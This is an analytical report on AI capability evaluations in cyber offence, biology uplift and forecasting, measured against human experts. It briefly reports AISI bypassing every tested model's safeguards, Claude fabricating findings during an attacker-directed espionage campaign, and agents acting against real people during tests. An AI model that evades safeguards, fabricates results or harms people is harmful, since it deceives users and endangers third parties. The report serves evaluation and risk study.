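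Contests compare AI with people more directly. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, matching the human teams, but people did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps. These figures, reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), come from the organiser, which sells a product for testing AI agents. Later that year GPT-5 came 25th in one of the hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human field. By the end of 2025, then, AI had passed most human competitors on single challenges.

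### The cyber time horizon

AISI also uses single challenges to calculate a time horizon for cyber tasks. Its method resembles METR's, but it uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

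In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Both estimates draw partly on the same models, so they don't measure separate slow and fast periods. Leaving any one model out of the February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster rate doesn't depend on a single model. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks.

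Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 would have grown to less than an hour by May 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

AISI can't tell whether these two models mark the start of a faster trend, because the models have nearly saturated its test. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human completion times for the six longest tasks. Without the token limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the calculation possible, but the result understates what the models could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

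### "The Last Ones"

Outside a contest, an attacker has to chain many steps together. To test this, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. This is not the usual human baseline, because AISI has not reported how many people can finish the exercise or how long they took.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. This implies that its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, so its lead came mostly from the three it finished.

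GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that rise (p = 0.37, Fisher's exact test). But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, which is further evidence that the newer version was better.

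Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

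### "Zero Energy"

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

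AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
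| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models also did original security research during the exercise, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

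AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve on them. But several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details.
- The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to an intrusion.
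- AISI had switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, as they would not be for an ordinary customer.

The setup error most affects the claim that the models broke in, since AISI accepts that they effectively began inside the network. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. The next version of the range will test starting outside and inside the network separately.

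Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also said the test network may be more secure than many live ones, so the two views are consistent.

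AISI ran the exercise with no internet connection. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests over the summer after agents acted against real people. It could not resume most testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### OpenAI's threshold findings

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways to reach the Critical level:

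- finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and developing working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal

In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. In August, OpenAI said the same about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra met that threshold.

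On a like-for-like basis, the gap between the two levels is about six months, measured from when OpenAI could no longer rule out the first to when it could no longer rule out the second. The seven months between February and September don't measure how long models took to move between the levels, because the February finding was a precaution and the September finding was a positive judgement.

OpenAI gave three pieces of evidence for the Critical finding. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, in expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating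 system and built working attacks from them.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't fully establish the first route to Critical, which requires success in "many" systems. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published. It also had some reason to be careful about making the finding, because it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular, supports a more cautious reading. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have defined "hardened" differently.

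Irregular's detailed scores also help show what "Zero Energy" missed. On individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. On evasion challenges, they scored 52% and 51%. If that pattern holds on whole networks, the newest models have become much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection, and a good security team could still stop many of their attacks.

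AISI's results are the best independent support for OpenAI's finding. In "Zero Energy", GPT-6 Astra received only an objective and worked out its own attack on a hardened network. This closely resembles the second route to Critical. AISI designed and scored the exercise, although it depends on developers for early access and for versions without safeguards. The ExploitBench score and the browser and operating-system results come from OpenAI itself.

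Governments have partly checked some other claims by developers. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies did not say which systems were affected, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

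### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known early case, an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It also acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check them.

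Some security researchers doubted the account, noting that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other organisations would need to look for the same attackers and check the story. They also pointed out that the group relied largely on widely available tools and had little success, and they questioned whether the AI had been as independent as Anthropic said. Anthropic was reporting on the misuse of its own product, and outsiders could not see the logs behind its estimate.

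Even if the estimate is right, it is hard to interpret, because ordinary attack software also carries out most of the steps in many attacks once a person has started it. It would be more useful to know whether the group reached more targets, or needed fewer skilled people, than it would have without Claude, but Anthropic's account does not include that comparison. The account is reasonable evidence that attackers had begun to delegate long stretches of work to AI, but weak evidence of how much they gained by doing so.

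By late 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used tools built on language models against targets including federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit.

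The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a similar explanation in November. He expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at much greater scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Some attackers may already be finding new flaws too. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used one of these tools to discover a previously unknown flaw.

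It is unclear how much damage AI has added. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig reports that incident-response firms saw 30% to 100% more breaches in the previous month than a year earlier, but that count includes attacks made without AI. Canadian officials described cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. These cases are better evidence of speed, though they were selected.

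Attackers may soon have stronger models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its use or cut off access. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint assessment by the British and American governments published in July 2026, covers one such model. In separate tests, AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

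GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one in 2027. But AISI measured the gap on easier tests than "Zero Energy", and an open-weight model that keeps up on those could still fall short on a hardened network.

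## Biological capability in knowledge tests and laboratory trials

AI models began to outscore biologists with PhDs on written questions in early 2024, and on troubleshooting questions later that year. The only large laboratory trial, in the summer of 2025, did not show that AI helped novices complete a demanding set of tasks, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect. Developers have tightened their safeguards anyway, partly because they can no longer show that their models are too weak to help someone make a biological weapon.

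### From written answers to a weapon

To contribute to a biological attack, a model first has to know the relevant biology. It also has to work out why an experiment failed from incomplete evidence. Helping a novice in a laboratory is harder still, because the novice has to ask the right question, recognise bad advice, and carry out good advice by hand. A novice who managed all that would still need materials and equipment, and would have to produce a working weapon and use it without being caught.

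A high score at one stage does not measure performance at later stages. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that advises the US government, expected a lack of hands-on skill, reagents and equipment to hold back most users of AI in biotechnology.

AI can make success more likely even if it helps with only part of the work. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 1% chance of managing everything else. If AI doubles the first figure without changing the second, the overall chance rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. That is still very low for one person, but twice as many attempts would succeed.

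### Early studies of planning

Two studies published in January 2024 found little or no effect. Both tested written work, using models that are now several generations old.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, compared attack plans that people made with and without chatbots. Fifteen groups of three people, all with internet access, each worked on one of four scenarios, and in each scenario one group also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot (Walsh, 2024). The chatbots made no significant difference to how viable the plans were.

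The study had so few teams that one unusually able team could have changed the result. It therefore can't support the conclusion Walsh quotes from its publication, that chatbots don't make a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups more likely.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

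RAND later published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), where Brent and McKelvey argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Examples can show that a model offers relevant guidance, but not how often users would succeed by following it or how much further they would get than with a search engine.

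### Tests against expert biologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories but excludes explicitly hazardous material. For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their own specialties and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

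The experts' low average score suggests that the questions cover know-how that few virologists have, or that experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. The result is strong evidence that o3 had unusually broad knowledge, but weaker evidence that it could do a virologist's job.

Many of the questions include images, and some developers leave those questions out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the 107 text-only questions out of 279, on which experts averaged 21.1%. A model's score on this subset isn't a substitute for a score on the whole test, since the model may be worse at interpreting images.

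The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with people who have PhDs or similar professional experience. Its biology and chemistry tests each have more than 280 open-ended questions.

| Test | Experts' average | A model first scored higher | Best model by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
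| Biology troubleshooting, text only | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |

The percentages for the best models are calculated from AISI's statements that these models scored up to 60% higher than the experts on the biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting. Language models grade the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says checking these graders is still a significant part of its work. A grading error could change the size of the models' lead, but only a large error could reverse it.

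AISI also tested whether models help people write protocols (step-by-step plans for laboratory work). The odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply that about 54% of the AI group did.

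That is clear evidence of uplift in written work. AISI checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, but the odds ratio applies only to writing a plan. No crossing in laboratory work has been publicly reported, so a comparison with other abilities has to use the dates from written tests.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 and describes it as the largest and longest of its kind in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

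The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The group then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

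Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The tasks modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

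Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a large reduction in success or a large increase.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it would probably have missed an increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

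After seeing the outcome, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at such a task without AI, this estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The researchers estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

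The trial hasn't established that AI helps, because the interval includes no effect and a small reduction in success. But the interval also includes a doubling of success, which would matter if many people were trying. The trial is stronger evidence against very large effects, since an average uplift above 2.6 times would be hard to reconcile with the result.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

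At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the stage. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the stages are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task must have passed the first four, so a few capable people in one group could put it ahead at many stages.

The trial was easier than making a weapon in some respects, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. It may have been harder in other respects, because participants could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

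### Why strong test scores didn't lead to success

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching someone do it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped.

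Novices may also fail to get the help a model could give. Experts usually write benchmark questions, and they include the relevant details and use the right technical terms. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner would struggle to describe.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They studied a planning step in the DNA task that required no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who reached this step requested the correct materials. But many had requested several options, and in their last attempt only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

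Twelve people completed the task. The success rate at the manual work was 21% among the 56, which suggests that manual skill was the main obstacle, but 41% among the 29. The 41% figure may overstate how well everyone else could have done, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis makes it much less plausible that tacit knowledge alone explains the trial's result.

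A better model can correct its own planning mistakes more easily than it can improve a user's manual skill, which matters for predicting what newer models could do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it.

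These scores probably understate the models' judgment. The criteria reflect what the original laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The researchers, from the company Gamow Labs, had also reworked tasks that a model passed too easily.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a related test of 100 routine tasks and described it in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The test uses raw experimental data because the charts and images in scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what researchers see every day. Like *LabBench*, it tests agents working from data rather than people doing lab work by hand.

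No finished laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models appears to be public. The developer's own trials were at an early stage when *Beam Model Technical Report* appeared in November. One reason is that new models come out faster than researchers can finish trials. One of the 2025 trial's co-authors wrote in METR's account that a team of four spent more than a year on it and that four new frontier models came out while it was running.

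A repeat of the trial would also need many more participants or easier tasks. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core sequence, the trial would need roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A longer trial or easier tasks would reduce that number, but easier tasks would be less informative about dangerous work.

AISI mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. It says those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a comparison group, this pattern can't show that AI caused their success, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

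### Developers' thresholds

Developers made their first major decisions about biological risk before the trial's results were available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people make weapons, including biological ones. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

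In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach its High level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software, as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could provide such help, and it called the decision precautionary.

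Both decisions reflect the developers' uncertainty, and neither shows that a model could give a novice enough help. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The precautions were meant for this kind of uncertainty, so the trial's unclear result doesn't make them a mistake.

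Written tests had also become less useful for ruling out danger. While models scored below experts, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to give an attacker much help. Once models scored above experts, that argument no longer worked, but the scores still didn't show that a novice could succeed. METR therefore recommends that companies prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since safeguards take months to build.

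Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1. In June, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

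The CB-1 finding is a stronger claim than the precautionary decisions of 2025, but it remains a developer's judgement, and no public laboratory trial has confirmed it. There is better evidence that models help people write plans. In a planning trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 with a Claude model and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

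That trial's participants also differed from Hong and colleagues' novices. AI might help trained biologists more because they can spot bad advice and already have some laboratory skill, but they also need less help. METR calls for laboratory trials with experts, but warns that experts would be harder to recruit and that success at new research would be harder to define.

The protection from any of these decisions depends on how well the safeguards work. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Bypassing them for requests about biological misuse took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Open-weight models are harder to protect because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals.

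## Comparing the records by when they passed human experts

AI matched the weakest group of people in each record at roughly the same time for coordination skills and dangerous capabilities. It has outperformed leading specialists on written biology questions and has probably matched them at forecasting. No public test has compared it with top negotiators or professional mediators, so which kind of skill appears to have reached human level first depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

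The records also use different units: Brier points for forecasting accuracy, shares of surplus for bargaining, hours of task length for autonomy, and percent correct for biology. Comparing them requires a common scale.

| Scale | Calculation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crossing | Find the first public result in which AI matches or beats a stated group of people | The groups are equally strong in every record, and testing began before AI passed them |
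| Share of the gap closed per year | Divide the yearly improvement by the distance from a starting score to the human score | Starting scores mean the same thing in every record, and each part of the gap is equally hard to close |
| Years of progress remaining | Divide the distance still to go by the yearly improvement | Progress continues at the same pace |

If AI beats human experts the first time anyone runs a test, it may have been good enough to do so long before that date. This is a problem for mediation, where AI won the first large comparison with human mediators. It may also affect virology, where o3 scored almost twice the specialists' average and an earlier model could already have passed them. Metaculus has run its forecasting contests since 2024, when the bots were clearly behind, so its results give a better idea of when AI caught up.

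### Forecasting measured by rates of progress

Forecasting has enough dated scores to work through the other two scales. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Therefore

share of the gap closed = (0.131 − 0.101) / (0.131 − 0.081) = 60%

The two models came out 23 months apart, so AI closed about 31% of the gap per year. But that figure depends on starting with GPT-4. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If we start from that score instead, the gap is 0.169, and the same improvement closes only 9% of it per year. Comparing forecasting with biology would require equivalent starting points in both, and it is unclear what those would be. The last part of the gap may also be harder to close than the first, as Bastani and colleagues warned.

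To estimate the years remaining, take the 0.017-point gap that Bastani and colleagues reported in January 2026 and the trend of 0.016 points a year:

years remaining = 0.017 / 0.016 ≈ 1.1

The leading xAI system made its forecasts in October 2025, so this points to November 2026, the same month as the published projection. The Forecasting Research Institute judged parity likely in July 2026, four months earlier but well within the projection's 95% interval of January 2026 to November 2027.

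The method did much worse on market questions alone. In spring 2026, Good Judgment put the superforecasters' Brier score on these questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. Models that could see market prices had been improving by 0.015 points a year, which would close the gap in another 16 months. Models that couldn't see prices had been improving by 0.036 points a year, which would close it in under seven. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters by July. Both rates came from models that the institute had run with basic prompts, so they did not account for a jump from better scaffolds.

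Scaffolds also help explain why different tests gave different dates. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, based on models that all used one standard prompt. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus found elsewhere that specialised scaffolds were worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Subtracting nine months from mid-2027 gives autumn 2026, close to the ForecastBench projection.

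Even projections from a single benchmark can look inconsistent. In October 2025 the institute projected parity on market questions for March 2026 and on dataset questions for June 2026, but overall parity only for November 2026. The overall score is the average of the two. One likely reason for the later date is that different models led on each type of question, so AI could match people on both types before any single model did.

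These calculations aren't possible for most of the other records. Mediation and strategic judgment have too few comparable results to give a yearly rate, and a time horizon has no human score for AI to reach. The date of crossing is the only scale that applies to all eight records.

### Eight records and three groups of people

In the table below, ordinary people are those not selected for skill at the task. Trained people include hobbyists who practise it, students who have studied it, and professionals working on unfamiliar problems. Leading specialists have an outstanding record or are working in their own field. "Not tested" means that there is no public result comparing AI with that group.

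| Record | Ordinary people | Trained people | Leading specialists | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | October 2025 | Early 2025 | July 2026 (probable) | Bastani and colleagues; Wilson and Bash; Forecasting Research Institute |
| Diplomacy | Not tested | 2022 | Not tested | Bakhtin and colleagues |
| Bargaining | 2025 | 2026 | Not tested | Qian and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| Mediation | 2024 | 2024 | Not tested | Tan and colleagues; Tessler and colleagues |
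| Strategic judgment | Not tested | Not tested | Not crossed | Arnal and colleagues |
| Autonomy | Not tested | Late 2024 | Not crossed | METR; Kirgis and colleagues |
| Cyber | Not tested | 2025 | Not crossed | Help Net Security |
| Biology | Not tested | Early 2024 | 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Götting and colleagues |

Several of these entries are debatable. The machine-learning experts who lost to AI agents in 2024 count as trained people because they had only two hours on tasks that were new to them. METR's time horizons likewise reflect people who are new to a project. Autonomy is marked "not crossed" because of the two research projects in which the original authors rejected the AI's results. Strategic judgment is marked "not crossed" because of a test of business plans that favoured the experts, who had written the questions.

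In cyber, GPT-5 finished 25th in a hard contest in 2025, so the leading human teams were still ahead. Newer models are far stronger, but no public contest has compared them with those teams. The UK AI Security Institute says models first completed "expert-level" cyber tasks in 2025, but these tasks have no human score for comparison. The institute says such tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, while the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says "up to 10 years".

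If each row is dated by the weakest group that AI has passed, Diplomacy, a coordination skill, comes first, in 2022. It is followed by biology in early 2024, mediation and autonomy later that year, and forecasting, bargaining and cyber in 2025. Coordination skills and dangerous capabilities are thoroughly mixed in this order.

That reading favors coordination skills, because the weakest human group in mediation had no training, while the weakest in biology had PhDs. AI passed leading specialists first in biology, in 2025, and then in forecasting, in 2026. Diplomacy, which came first in the earlier reading, has no known date by this standard, and neither do bargaining and mediation. These dates are unknown because the relevant tests haven't been run, and counting them as failures would make dangerous capabilities look far ahead.

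### Written answers and live tasks

Biology's lead depends entirely on written questions. No public trial has shown AI matching specialists at laboratory work, or even clearly helping novices complete a demanding sequence of tasks. If only live tasks count, AI has not been shown to pass experts in biology, and forecasting is the only record in which it has probably matched leading specialists, so the order reverses again and forecasting comes before biology.

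Forecasts are also written answers, but real events determine their scores, and the forecast itself is what the user wants. An answer about a failed experiment is useful only if someone can act on it in a laboratory. Passing human experts on written answers is therefore closer to practical use in forecasting than in biology.

News reports can obscure this difference. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says the institute used a real laboratory to test its almost fivefold uplift for non-experts, but that figure covers only writing plans.

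The results for mediation are similarly split. AI beat trained amateurs at writing statements for groups holding real deliberations, but its advantage over untrained mediators in live disputes was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2024 dates therefore apply to drafting, since AI has not been shown to surpass humans at settling disputes.

### What makes a fair human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites guidance on human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. The guidance recommends that testers calculate beforehand how many people they need, recruit them in a way that avoids a biased sample, and report the same statistics and uncertainty for people as for models. It also recommends disclosing any change to the human version of a test, such as shortening it to save money.

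*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds that people and AI should get the same instructions, response format and tools. It recommends testing a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That suits its aim of measuring general intelligence, but hardly anyone in such a sample could mediate a border dispute or troubleshoot a virology experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* considers experts the most useful comparison for chemical and biological tests.

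Burnell and colleagues also propose measuring AI by the share of people it outperforms, which puts every test on a scale from 0% to 100%. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and GPT-5 beat 93% of the human entrants in a hacking contest. These similar percentages don't show that AI was equally advanced in both fields, because the two comparison groups were selected differently.

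Dating a crossing also requires a rule for deciding when AI has matched people. Counting a match once the difference is no longer statistically significant can date the crossing too early, because small, noisy tests can easily miss a real human lead. By that rule, the Metaculus bots matched the professionals in the fourth quarter of 2024, when they trailed by 8.9 points with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1. The next season, they were clearly behind again.

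A better rule sets the largest acceptable human lead and requires the interval to exclude any larger lead. Suppose a ministry would accept bots that trail professionals by up to five points. The 2024 result fails, because the bots could have been 18.8 points behind. The spring 2026 interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, just passes. It would fail with a four-point limit, so the date of crossing still depends on how much accuracy the user will give up.

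### How far the dates can move

In forecasting, these choices can change the date. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier backtest on two ForecastBench rounds in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. Accepting that result would move parity with superforecasters back to 2025. But the questions had already resolved, and the system's developers acknowledged that some search results might have revealed the answers. Their live test had only 64 questions and did not include superforecasters.

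Dating a crossing by the first favourable result also makes the date depend partly on luck. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. The institute says models reached parity on these questions in May. A sensible rule would count a crossing only if it lasted for a fixed period.

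Publication delays have the opposite effect. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, but the results showing that AI had overtaken the general public appeared that October. This helps explain why the table shows AI passing hobbyists before it passed the general public. The hobbyists' date comes from a public contest in early 2025, where a bot built on OpenAI's o1 beat most entrants. Differences of a few months between rows are therefore too small to mean much.

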